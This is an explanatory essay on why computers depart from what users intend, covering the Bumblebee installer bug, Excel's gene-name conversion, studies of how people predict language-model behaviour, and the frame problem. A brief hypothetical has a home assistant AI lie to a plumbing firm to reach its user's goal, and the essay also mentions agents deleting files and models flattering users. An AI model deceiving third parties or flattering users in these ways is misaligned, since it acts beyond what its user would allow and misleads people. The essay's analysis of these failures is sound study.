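# Why computers do not do what people expect, and whether that can be fully fixed

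## How an instruction turns into behaviour nobody wanted

People give computers instructions by typing commands, pressing buttons, writing programs and, increasingly, asking in ordinary language. They expect the computer to interpret an instruction roughly as a sensible colleague would, but it often does something else. This gap between what people expect and what the computer does is as old as programming, and it also occurs, in other forms, with AI systems that accept requests in plain English.

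Intent is what a person wants done, including conditions they never state. The instruction is the words, command or program they give, and it nearly always leaves out part of the intent. Someone who asks a colleague to clear the meeting room by noon does not add that the projector should stay on the ceiling. That is an unstated requirement, a condition the person takes for granted and would insist on if asked. Such omissions rarely cause trouble between two people, because the colleague fills in most of what is missing. A computer may be unable to fill in what is missing, or may fill in the wrong thing.

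### From intent to what the person sees

There are several steps between wanting something and getting it, and something can be lost at each. An example from Joel on Software's *Figuring Out What They Expected*, a chapter on designing user interfaces, illustrates these steps. Someone builds a web page in an editor that looks like a word processor, and puts a photograph on it. She wants the page to keep showing the photograph. Her instruction is a click on "insert picture", which already leaves out part of what she wants, because it doesn't specify that the photograph should still appear after she tidies her photo folder.

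The program then handles the photograph differently from a word processor, which would copy it into the document. HTML, the format of web pages, keeps pictures in separate files, so the editor records only where the photograph is. When she later deletes the original, the page loses its picture. She had no reason to suspect this would happen, because when she inserted the photograph, the screen looked just as it would have if the editor had made a copy.

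Joel on Software uses "user model" for her idea of how the program works and "program model" for how it really works. User models tend to be simple. With three windows open in Microsoft Windows, most people would guess that pressing Alt+Tab twice leads to the third window, but it leads back to the first. The chapter advises asking five or six people what they expect and then changing the program, because users do not read manuals or dialog boxes. The web editor, for instance, could copy the photograph into a folder beneath the page.

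The person who gives an instruction often did not write the program that carries it out. Someone running an installer, for example, gives one short command, but somebody else has decided what that command will do. Programmers sometimes work from a specification, a statement of what a system should do that is precise enough to check its behaviour against. More often they have a looser idea in their heads, which they too have to turn into words that a machine will process.

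### Literal execution: the Bumblebee installer

Bumblebee was free software for Linux laptops with two graphics chips, one built in and one made by Nvidia. In late May 2011 its author, Martin Juhl, added a line to the installation script that should have deleted a single directory, `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`. The line read:

`rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`

There is a space after `/usr`.

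Scripts like this one run in the shell, the program that reads commands on a Linux system and starts the programs they name. GNU's *Simple Commands*, a page of the Bash manual, defines a command as a sequence of words separated by blanks, which are spaces or tabs. The first word generally names the program to run, and the rest are its arguments, the things it should work on or the options it should use. By this rule, Juhl's line has four words: `rm`, the program that deletes files; `-rf`, a pair of options; `/usr`; and `/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`. The shell therefore passed `rm` two paths, although Juhl intended only one.

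The options made things worse. The letter r tells `rm` to delete a directory together with everything inside it. The letter f makes it ignore files that do not exist and skip confirmation prompts, according to the program's manual page, Arch Linux's *RM(1)*. So `rm` deleted `/usr`, where a Linux system keeps most of its programs and libraries, without a confirmation prompt. It then moved on to the second path. Santos points out in *It Happened* that this path was a product of the typing error and probably existed on nobody's machine. Without the letter f, an error message would have appeared at that point, but `/usr` would already have been deleted. By default, `rm` guards against deleting `/`, the directory that contains all the others, but it does not protect `/usr` in the same way. File permissions did not stop the deletion either, because people usually run installers with an administrator's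 rights.

The first report came quickly, on 25 May. In *nvidia/nvidia systems* (2011), a thread on a mailing list for Linux users with such laptops, Lévesque described an installation that stopped halfway and left a test partition with no `/usr` directory. Santos quotes a bug report from another user, who had to reinstall Linux. The blog post *lesson learned from a sad story of bumblebee* reproduces the fix, which removed one space and changed the version number from 1.4.31 to 1.4.32. According to Juhl's *The /usr bug* (2011), at most a handful of people lost anything, though the mistake drew 200,000 visits in 24 hours once word spread.

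This is literal execution, which means carrying out an instruction exactly as written, whatever the person meant. The shell and `rm` both behaved as their manuals describe.

Any programmer who reads the line can still see what Juhl meant, because hardly anyone wants to delete `/usr` and the second path looks like the end of a longer one. Software can make limited use of that knowledge. ShellCheck, a tool that examines scripts before they run, now warns about commands that delete system directories, and its documentation gives the Bumblebee line as the example. ShellCheck also lets a script's author turn the warning off, because people occasionally do want to delete such directories, for instance when working on a copy of a system inside another system.

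### Misreading: gene names in Excel

Spreadsheet programs such as Microsoft Excel guess whether the data a person types, pastes or opens is text, a number or a date. This is mostly convenient for household accounts and sales figures. But when a geneticist types SEPT2, which was for years the official symbol of a human gene, Excel stores it as the date 2 September.

When Excel mistakes a gene name for a date, it stores the date as a count of days since the start of 1900. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) explains that if someone then changes the cell's format to "number" or "text" and saves the file, only a five-digit number remains. The letters the scientist typed are lost, and Excel never notifies the user. Misreading here means acting on a wrong guess about what the person meant.

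These errors are common. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported wrongly converted names in about one-fifth of the papers with Excel gene lists in leading genomics journals. Abeysooriya and colleagues expected the share to fall after the attention this finding received. They screened open-access genomics articles published from 2014 to 2020, checked every suspect file by hand, and confirmed errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 articles with Excel gene lists, or 30.9%. The yearly figure stayed between 28% and 33%.

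The rise from a fifth to nearly a third probably does not mean that scientists had become more careless. The later study covered many more journals, and its software also detected the five-digit numbers, which accounted for about 16% of the affected files in a subsample. Some researchers argue that the errors hardly matter to a paper's conclusions, while Abeysooriya and colleagues see them as a sign of a larger problem, because errors in a spreadsheet with thousands of rows give no warning and are very hard to find.

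The guess can depend on the computer's language setting as well as the data. In a few files, the gene name AGO2 became a date in August, apparently because the researchers' computers were set to a language such as Italian or Spanish, where the month is *agosto*. TAMM41 became a date in January, which is *tammikuu* in Finnish.

A careful user could prevent this by formatting the cells as plain text beforehand, but in 2021 there was still no way to turn off the date conversion. By then, geneticists had already started renaming genes to avoid the problem. The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names of human genes, had revised its guidelines, and HGNC's *New Guidelines 2020* (2020) lists a solution to the Excel date problem among the changes. Progress Educational Trust, a charity that reports on genetics, counted 27 human genes renamed in the year to August 2020; SEPT1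 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1.

Microsoft then added a setting in October 2023 that switches the conversion off, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023), but conversion is still the default. Even with the setting changed, Excel may still treat entries such as JAN-1 or JAN 1 as dates, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*.

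The shell might have spared `/usr` if it had not taken the command literally, but Excel damaged the gene names by guessing at what its users meant. LibreOffice and Gnumeric, two rival spreadsheets, left the names alone when Abeysooriya and colleagues tried them. So neither more guessing nor less is a general cure. Some knowledge of the situation would have helped in both cases, as it helps a person reading a column of three hundred gene symbols to see that the fortieth is not a date.

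### Overreach: the right goal by the wrong means

A system can also understand both an instruction and the goal behind it, and still do something its user would never have accepted. Suppose a woman asks a home assistant program to get a plumber to the house today to fix a dripping tap. No firm has a free slot, so the program writes to one that a pipe has burst and water is coming through the ceiling, and a plumber arrives within the hour. She has the plumber she asked for, but she would not have agreed to the lie, and it never occurred to her to forbid it.

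Overreach happens when a system reaches the requested goal by steps the person would not have allowed. It requires a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, so the shell, which only carries out the command it is given, cannot fail in this way. Most systems that now choose their own steps for everyday requests are products of training.

### Language models and agents

When people write every step of a program, a fault can be traced to a particular line, as Juhl's was to line 351 of a file called install.sh. A trained program also relies on values that no person chose. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an early example, the checkers programs of the day. Their programmers listed factors, such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, and gave each a numerical weight. The program then chose the move with the highest total. From time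 to time it stopped playing, went through the record of earlier games and worked out which weights best fitted the won games. The programmer had written the procedure for adjusting the weights, but their new values came from the games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, the program was clearly better than the person who had programmed it.

A language model is an AI system that works on the same principle, but with billions of weights instead of a handful. Developers first train it on large amounts of text to predict what is likely to come next in a passage. Then they train it to follow instructions, using examples of good answers and scores for its own attempts. Each score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Nobody writes code specifying what the model should do when a user asks for a plumber. This helps users, because the model can respond to ordinary language and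 fill in some of what a request leaves out. But the developers' intentions affect the model's behaviour only through the examples and scores. When the behaviour is wrong, there is no typing error to correct, so the developers change the training and test the model again. They cannot be certain that they changed only what they meant to change.

An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on files, accounts or websites over many steps. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes the next command, often with nobody watching in between. One sentence from a user can lead to dozens of commands. Many of them go to the same kind of shell that ran the Bumblebee installer, which runs a model's commands as literally as a person's. If an agent misreads a request, the shell can therefore carry out the misreading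 exactly, which is one way agents have deleted people's files.

### Early statements of the problem

Writers on computing disagreed from the start about why computers do not do what people expect. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in nineteenth-century England, recalled in his 1864 memoirs that two members of Parliament had asked him whether a machine would give the right answers if someone entered the wrong figures. He could not understand the confusion of ideas that would lead anyone to ask this.

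Ada Lovelace published her notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843. In Note G, reprinted in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she wrote that the engine could originate nothing and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Our knowledge of how to give the order therefore limits what we get.

Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that machines often surprised him, largely because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and then forgotten the assumptions he had made. He added that it is a fallacy to think that someone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

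Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast for anyone to interrupt, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one "which we really desire". His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy.

People today explain the gap between what computers do and what people expect in roughly four ways. One person can hold more than one of these views, but they differ on what would close the gap and whether anything could. The first view blames people's expectations, because the machine does what its makers built it to do and people expect something else. The second is that machines lack common sense, the everyday knowledge and judgment people use to fill in what is unsaid. The third is that no instruction, however long, can state everything a person wants. The fourth and most hopeful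 view is that machines can learn what people mean from examples and corrections, much as a new employee does, and that the gap will shrink as they learn.

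## The view that the fault lies in people's expectations

The shell that deleted `/usr` split Martin Juhl's line at the spaces, as its manual describes, so anyone who knew that rule and noticed the extra space could have predicted the result. People who hold the first view think most surprises are like this one. In their view, a computer's behaviour follows from its program and inputs, and people are surprised because they predict it with the wrong model. They have dealt with human listeners all their lives, so they expect a computer to work out what they meant and quietly correct small mistakes, as a person would.

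Researchers can test this view. If it is right, people's mistakes about computers should consistently come from treating a computer like another person. People should also predict each other's behavior better than a computer's. Teaching them a better model of how computers work should narrow the gap between what they expect and what computers do.

### Beginners who expect a mind in the machine

Some of the earliest evidence comes from people learning to program. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, argued that beginners from primary school to college make the same kinds of mistake whatever programming language they use. He sorted them into three classes: parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism.

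Parallelism is the belief that several lines of a program are active at once. In *Why Is programming an unnatural activity?*, Thomas (2012) describes a short program whose first line prints "Hello" if a number called Size equals 10. The lines after it count Size up to 10 and print each value. Eight of 15 high-school students, all in their second year of programming, predicted that "Hello" would appear after the 10. But the computer checks the first line only once, before the counting starts. By contrast, someone who tells a colleague "if the courier comes, sign for the parcel" expects the instruction to hold all afternoon.

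Intentionality is the belief that a program has goals and can see what will happen elsewhere in its code. *Ghosts in the Machine*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, tells a story that fits this description. A beginner's program to add up the cost of some apples and carrots always printed zeros, because the lines that printed the totals came before the lines that calculated them. When a tutor pointed this out, the student replied that the right solution was logical and that "the computer should reorder the instructions the right way."

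Egocentrism is the belief that a program contains more of its author's meaning than the code expresses. The same essay describes an extreme case, in which a student had to write a program in BASIC, a language for beginners, to calculate an oatmeal cookie recipe for any number of people. He came to his college's math lab because his program would not run. It told the computer to preheat the oven to 350, combine all the ingredients in a large mixing bowl and mix until smooth. A person could follow these instructions, but BASIC has no commands for them, and the program left out the calculation the assignment asked for.

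Pea traced all three classes to one "superbug", the default assumption that there is a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language, with intelligent powers of interpretation. Some beginners come close to stating this assumption outright. A tutor in Yudkowsky's essay had several students who filled their programs with comments politely telling the computer what to put on the screen. Comments are notes for human readers, and the computer skips them. When the tutor asked one student why, the student asked how else the computer would understand.

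Yudkowsky took these stories from a website that collects funny ones, so they illustrate the mistake but are weak evidence of how common it is. He used them to argue that people imagine a program as a set of instructions to a small ghost inside the machine, which reads them and decides how to follow them, when in fact there is only the program. Programmers still don't foresee everything their programs will do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, found better moves than its makers could have written into it, though every move resulted from their code.

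### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who studied how people use everyday objects, divided the user's difficulties into two gulfs. The gulf of execution lies between wanting something and getting the computer to do it. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the computer did and the user's understanding of it, including whether it was right (both summarised in Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*).

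The woman who put a photograph on her web page crossed the gulf of execution with one click, but she never crossed the gulf of evaluation, because nothing on the screen showed that the editor had not copied the picture. Geneticists who paste a thousand gene names into Excel are in a similar position. Someone who thinks of the computer as a sensible listener has little reason to check what it did, so this mistaken model probably causes much of its harm at the gulf of evaluation.

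Subramonyam and colleagues have since proposed a third gulf, the gulf of envisioning, for AI systems that accept ordinary language. Before giving any instruction, the user has to predict what such a flexible tool could produce and how it might interpret an ambiguous request.

### Predicting what a language model will get right

Nobody can try a language model on every question, so people try it on a few and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, named this step the human generalization function and worked out how to measure it. The function takes a question and the model's answer, both of which a person has seen, and returns the person's belief about whether the model will get another question right.

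The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for the estimate again. The change in the estimate is the generalization. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI test questions, and ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

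People generalized in predictable ways. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one pair that did not, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for a simple formula that used only whether the model's first answer was right. Wrong answers also had more effect than right ones, and wrong answers to easy questions were particularly damaging. One participant explained a lower estimate by saying that the model "had a problem with an easy question". A teacher might reason the same way about a pupil, and would usually be right.

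When people see a language model answer one question correctly, they often misjudge what else it can do. Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly worked out what share of extra income a household would spend. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a plain sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. The model also kept track of three friends swapping positions in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identically worded puzzle.

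Vafa and colleagues conclude from this that a more capable model can do worse on the work people give it. They imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. A user who tries the weaker model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. The same user sees the stronger model do some multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of problem. If the three kinds are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong.

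To see whether this happens with real models, they compared eight of them at different levels of caution. A user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right treats relying on a wrong answer and passing up a right one as equally bad. GPT-4, then the most capable of the eight, came first by this standard. It came last for a user who demands 99% confidence, which means treating a wrong answer as 99 times worse than a missed right one. This reversal is weaker evidence than the survey itself, because the scores at 99% were close, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model, and they depend on BERT's predictions of what people would believe. All eight models are also now old. The arithmetic example doesn't depend on any particular model, though, and the same thing can happen whenever a system's abilities are uneven in a way that people don't expect.

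The most direct support for the first view is a smaller test by the same researchers on chemistry and logic questions. This time some of the answers came from people and some from language models, and participants did not know which. Both their confident predictions that an answer would be right and their predictions of a mistake were correct more often when a human had answered. Their rules of thumb suited human answers, and because they did not know who or what had answered, they could not tell when to stop using them.

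### Predicting what an AI system will choose

Many requests, such as deciding how much to risk or give away, have no right answer because the choice depends on the person. Someone who hands such a decision to an AI system needs to know what it will choose. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment that tested whether 300 people in the United States could predict such choices. Participants first made nine choices of their own, with small sums of real money at stake. Then they read the instructions an AI chatbot had received for making the same choices on behalf of a human user, and predicted its average choice. They earned a bonus for each prediction within 10%. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, though participants did not know this.

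Four of the nine problems from He and colleagues show the pattern:

| Problem | People's own average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | The AI's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |

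People expected the AI to choose much as people do. In eight of the nine problems, their average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the average human choice to the AI's actual choice. In the other problem, the bet with a 35% chance, people expected the AI to bet slightly more than they did, but it bet far less.

Participants also expected the AI to resemble them personally. In the 100-token problem, those who gave ten tokens more themselves predicted, on average, that the AI would give about three and a half tokens more. The same link appeared in a giving problem they had never faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. He and colleagues expect this second tendency to outlast any particular model. Newer systems may come closer to what people expect on average, but if people with different tastes all expect the same system to share their own, most of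 them must be wrong.

Later in 2025 the researchers asked 300 other people to predict what human participants would choose. These people projected their own tastes onto strangers about as strongly, yet their average predictions were much more accurate. On one bet, participants staked an average of 85 tokens out of 200, and the average prediction was 84. It is reasonable to assume that other people are like oneself, because people are mostly fairly alike.

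The experiment was limited because GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first and knew nothing about the user. A system that knew its user well might be easier to predict. The experiment also used economists' standard problems, which few people ask a chatbot to solve. Still, He and colleagues prove that, because of the general mistake, an improvement in an AI system can leave people worse off.

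Suppose, for example, that the loss from a poor decision is the square of the error, and that a woman with no time to study a problem can follow her usual habit at an expected loss of 1. An AI system would be off by 2.2, for a loss of 4.84, so she should not use it. She thinks the error is half its real size, 1.1, and expects a loss of 1.21. That is still more than 1, so she keeps to her habit. Then the developers reduce the error to 1.8. She now thinks it is 0.9 and expects a loss of 0.81, so she lets the system decide, and the actual loss is 3.24.

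People may misjudge even the chatbots they set up themselves. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked people to write the instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predict what traits it would have. The researchers compared these predictions with a measure based on the model's internal activity. For empathy, for example, they had a small language model answer the same questions under instructions to show compassion and under instructions to stay detached, and took the average difference in activity as the direction of empathy. Then they measured how far each participant's instructions moved the model in that direction. By this measure, participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. The measure is itself a prediction, because it is taken before the chatbot has said anything, and the chatbot could behave differently in a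 long conversation.

### Would training users close the gap?

If the fault lies in people's expectations, teaching people the rules is an attractive remedy for ordinary software, but it does not prevent typing slips like Juhl's. The rule behind his mistake can be stated in one sentence, and since he wrote installation scripts, he presumably knew it already. Warnings have a mixed record too, since publicity about damaged gene names did not make such errors any rarer.

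Practice with AI does not seem to help much by itself. In a study by He and colleagues, people who used AI tools more often predicted the chatbot's choices no more accurately than others, and projected their own tastes onto it about as much. The study compared existing users, who rarely find out how far off their guesses were, so it leaves open whether a course with regular feedback would help. Karny and colleagues showed some participants a chart of their chatbot's predicted traits while they were designing it. These participants liked the chart and trusted the chatbot more, but they did not revise their instructions any differently from participants without it.

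An experiment by Anthis and colleagues is more encouraging. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complicated ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Those who saw more failures bid less, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five.

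The researchers had also predicted that failures on simple diagrams would put people off more than failures on complicated ones. A person who can draw a complicated diagram can draw a simple one, so a tool that manages the complicated diagram but fails on the simple one should seem unpredictable. The bids hardly differed, at 23 cents after simple failures and 25 after complicated ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers expected several simple failures to widen the difference, but they did not. In a questionnaire, participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams lowered their general opinion of AI's usefulness more, but their bids did not clearly reflect this.

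Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept a machine that fails in ways humans don't if they can see the pattern in its failures. People aren't confused, for example, when a calculator is very good at arithmetic and can't do anything else. The pattern was easy to see in the experiment because the diagrams were shown in order of difficulty, or nearly in order, and were followed by a summary. The pattern in a language model's failures is seldom as easy to see.

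*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) proposes a short account of how such systems work, which a course for users could teach. It is meant both for people who mistake a chatbot for a developing mind and for people who dismiss it as autocomplete. One part distinguishes what a model learned in training from what is in the current conversation and from what the product stores elsewhere. Someone who understands this will no longer assume that a chatbot permanently learns whatever they tell it. That is useful, but a user who has mastered the whole account still can't predict which of two nearly identical soccer puzzles a chatbot will get wrong, or whether it will advise walking to a car wash.

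The first view is weakest where it says that people use the wrong mental model, since this suggests that a right one is available. The shell's manual provides one. A language model's output likewise follows from its weights, its input and the way the software picks each next word, but nobody has turned those billions of weights into rules that a person could learn, and even its developers are often surprised. Training can teach users to check results and to distrust a good first impression, but it can't yet teach them what to expect in each case.

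### Who should adapt, and systems that talk like people

Other critics accept that users and machines disagree but object to blaming the users. Cairns and Thimbleby (2018), in *From premature semantics to mature interaction programming*, use the pocket calculator as their example, a device that seems to match everyone's expectations. Suppose a nurse working out a dose wants to type 1.5 but presses the decimal point twice. On the iPhone calculator they examined, the second press had no effect, because a number can have only one point. When she presses delete to remove the extra point, she removes the only one. She then types 5 and the screen shows 15, a tenfold error, and nobody knows how many such errors in hospitals begin this way.

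In Cairns and Thimbleby's terms, "the system had a different semantics from the user". The programmer settled on a simpler language than the user needed, usually without noticing there was a choice. Schools respond by teaching children not to trust calculators, which Cairns and Thimbleby compare to teaching people to drive cars with poor brakes. This is still a mismatch between a machine and an expectation, as a defender of the first view could point out, but the expectation is sensible because delete removes the last thing typed almost everywhere else. It is also easier for one programmer to fix the key once than to teach every new user how it behaves.

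The objection seems even stronger for chatbots. Their makers chose to have them answer in fluent sentences, apologise and call themselves "I", which encourages people to treat them as listeners. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversation in ordinary language made people see a system as more humanlike.

The reply is that people expected computers to understand them even before computers were made to seem conversational. Pea's beginners used programming languages with no conversational manner, yet they assumed that the computer had a hidden mind. He and colleagues point to research going back to the 1990s in which people applied social habits to computers while knowing that they were not human. A plainer manner might weaken the expectation, but would be unlikely to remove it. Removing it would not always be an improvement either, because some of what beginners expected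 has since become reasonable. The student who thought that the computer should reorder his lines was wrong about his programming language, but a language model can now do it for him.

People do not expect AI systems to be human in every respect, either. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) compared what people want when they ask an AI system and another person the same question, and found that they wanted objective information from the AI significantly more often. The models did not adjust for this. When they were asked to describe what users seeking personal advice wanted, the most common two-word phrase in their answers was "seeking validation". Someone who asks a chatbot whether they behaved badly may therefore want an objective judgment but get the comfort that a friend would offer.

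In this case the users distinguished between a machine and a human listener, but the models, trained on conversations between people, did not. Cheng and colleagues could reduce the flattery by adjusting the models' internal activity associated with such assumptions about the user, so the users' expectations did not have to change.

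## The view that machines lack common sense

A colleague reading over Martin Juhl's shoulder could have stopped him from releasing the Bumblebee installer, because she would have known that he could not have wanted to delete `/usr`. People who hold this view think the shell lacked that kind of knowledge. They want to give computers this knowledge rather than lower users' expectations.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a way to give computers common sense in 1959. His program, the Advice Taker, would hold facts about the world as sentences in a formal language and look for a course of action that it could prove, from those sentences, would achieve its goal (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*). A person could improve such a program by telling it a fact it lacked, without rewriting it.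 McCarthy and Hayes thought the first task was to define even a naive view of the world precisely enough for a computer to act on it, and they expected this to be very difficult.

### An expert program without common sense

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, contained expert medical knowledge but very little other knowledge. It advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It prompted them for the patient's symptoms and laboratory results, accepted single words or standard phrases as answers, and recommended antibiotics. In this field, it scored better than medical students and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists.

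In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) listed what the medical program MYCIN could represent: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It could not represent doctors, hospitals or death. It barely represented patients, because it handled one at a time and could not compare two.

If a doctor entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that from loss of fluid, which MYCIN had no way to represent. MYCIN also could not handle new diseases such as Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after the program was finished. It replied "unrecognized response" when a doctor entered an unfamiliar bacterium.

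McCarthy called programs like this brittle, meaning they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limits. He left open whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, since a doctor using it would presumably know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment.

Somebody could have added a rule that cholera patients also need fluids. But each of MYCIN's rules paired a pattern to look for with an action to take, so it used a fact in only one way. People can use the same everyday fact in many ways. McCarthy's example is that things often make a noise when they collide. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, explain one, or work out that the dog will bark if an intruder steps on the gravel. McCarthy wanted to write facts in a form that a program could use for all these purposes, and he thought logic was the right language.

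### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes had already run into a problem with using logic in this way. They wanted to prove that one person could start a conversation with another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. To complete the proof, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

They needed this extra statement because a conclusion follows logically from a set of sentences only if it is true in every situation where the sentences are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simple example. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object gives it the new position. Someone takes a red object in the house, paints it blue and moves it to the garden. The program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because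 neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

The obvious solution is to add that moving an object does not affect its colour and that painting it does not affect its position. Researchers call such statements frame axioms. Two are enough here, but with *n* actions and *m* facts that can change, a programmer may need up to *m* × *n*, because most actions leave most facts alone. For 20 actions and 50 facts, that is up to 1,000 axioms, and one more action can add another 50. Few seem worth writing down. *Actions*, a set of lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005), gives the example that an object's colour does not change when Canada elects a new prime minister.

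It would be much easier to write a single rule that actions change nothing unless there is evidence that they do. Classical logic cannot express a rule with an open-ended list of exceptions, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Suppose the program has concluded that an object kept its colour when someone moved it. If it then learns that the object was moved into a pot of paint, it should drop that conclusion, but in classical logic the conclusion would still follow.

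Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a simple way round this. As Brachman and Levesque explain it, the programmer writes down only what actions change. For example, dropping a fragile object breaks it, a bomb breaks whatever is next to it, and repairing an object makes it whole. The programmer then assumes that this list is complete, so that nothing else can break or mend an object. Everything the program needs to know about breakage now fits into one statement. An object is broken after an action if and only if:

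- the action was dropping the object, and it is fragile; or
- the action was a bomb exploding next to the object; or
- the object was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

The general form, for any fact *F* and action *a*, is:

*F* is true after *a* ⇔ (*a* makes *F* true) or (*F* was true before *a*, and *a* does not make *F* false)

The second half of this formula replaces the frame axioms. Painting an object and making a telephone call are not listed among the actions that break or mend things, so the program can prove that a broken vase stays broken after either one. The method needs one such formula for each fact, and one statement for each action saying when it is possible. With 50 facts and 20 actions, that comes to 70 statements, plus some extra ones to tell the actions apart, whereas the frame axioms alone could have numbered 1,000.

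Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. It works only if the list of effects is complete and each action has a definite outcome. If a cat knocks the vase off a shelf and the list doesn't include cats, the program will still prove that the vase is whole. Other researchers have since dealt with harder cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow, logical problem as more or less solved.

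### The qualification problem

It is also hard to say when an action is possible. In Brachman and Levesque's slides, a robot can pick up an object if and only if it is holding nothing, the object is not too heavy and the robot is next to it. This rule fails if someone has glued the object to the table.

McCarthy and Hayes had noticed the same difficulty in their telephone example. They assumed that a person who looked up a number and dialled it would reach the other person, then listed seven ways this could fail. The page might be missing, the caller might be blind, someone might have inked out the number, the telephone company might have misprinted it, the other person might have got a telephone only recently, the system might be out of order, or the other person might suddenly be incapacitated. A programmer could add a condition to exclude each of these, but anyone can think of another.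 The impossibility of listing every condition for an action's success became known as the qualification problem.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested adding the word "normally" to the logic. If the other person is at home, dialling the number normally leads to a conversation, so the program can conclude that a call will probably lead to one unless it has contrary information, such as a report that the telephone system is down. They warned that the idea was very tentative, but by the 1980s researchers had several formal systems in which a new fact could overturn an old conclusion.

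People rely on similar defaults when they give each other instructions. In an example from McCarthy, a customer orders a bird cage and the builder makes it without a top. The customer refuses to pay because the bird might fly away, and a judge would side with the customer. If the builder had included a top and the bird turned out to be a penguin, the customer would still have to pay the full price unless the builder had known. Customers do not have to ask for a top because birds normally fly, but they do have to say if the bird is a penguin.

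Default assumptions let a program act without first ruling out everything that could go wrong, but it still has to recognise when something has. A program that assumes the telephone system is working could keep dialling a dead line if nobody has programmed it to recognise the sound of one.

### Dennett's three robots

A machine with all the facts it needs must still pick out the ones that matter and draw the obvious conclusions from them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated this in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has this fact in its memory but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

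The designers then build R1D1, which works out the consequences of a plan before acting on it. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has finished proving that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. Every action has countless consequences, so a machine that works through them one by one has no time left to act.

Their next robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off. R2D1 saves no time because it has to examine each consequence before it can ignore it.

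Dennett also used the name "frame problem" for this difficulty. In notes on the paper, McCarthy (1985) wrote that Dennett seemed to mean a more general problem about the consequences of actions, and thought "prediction problem" was a good name for it. Reiter's method gives a robot a short way to prove that the walls will keep their colour, but it does not solve this wider problem because it gives the robot no reason to think about the bomb instead of the walls.

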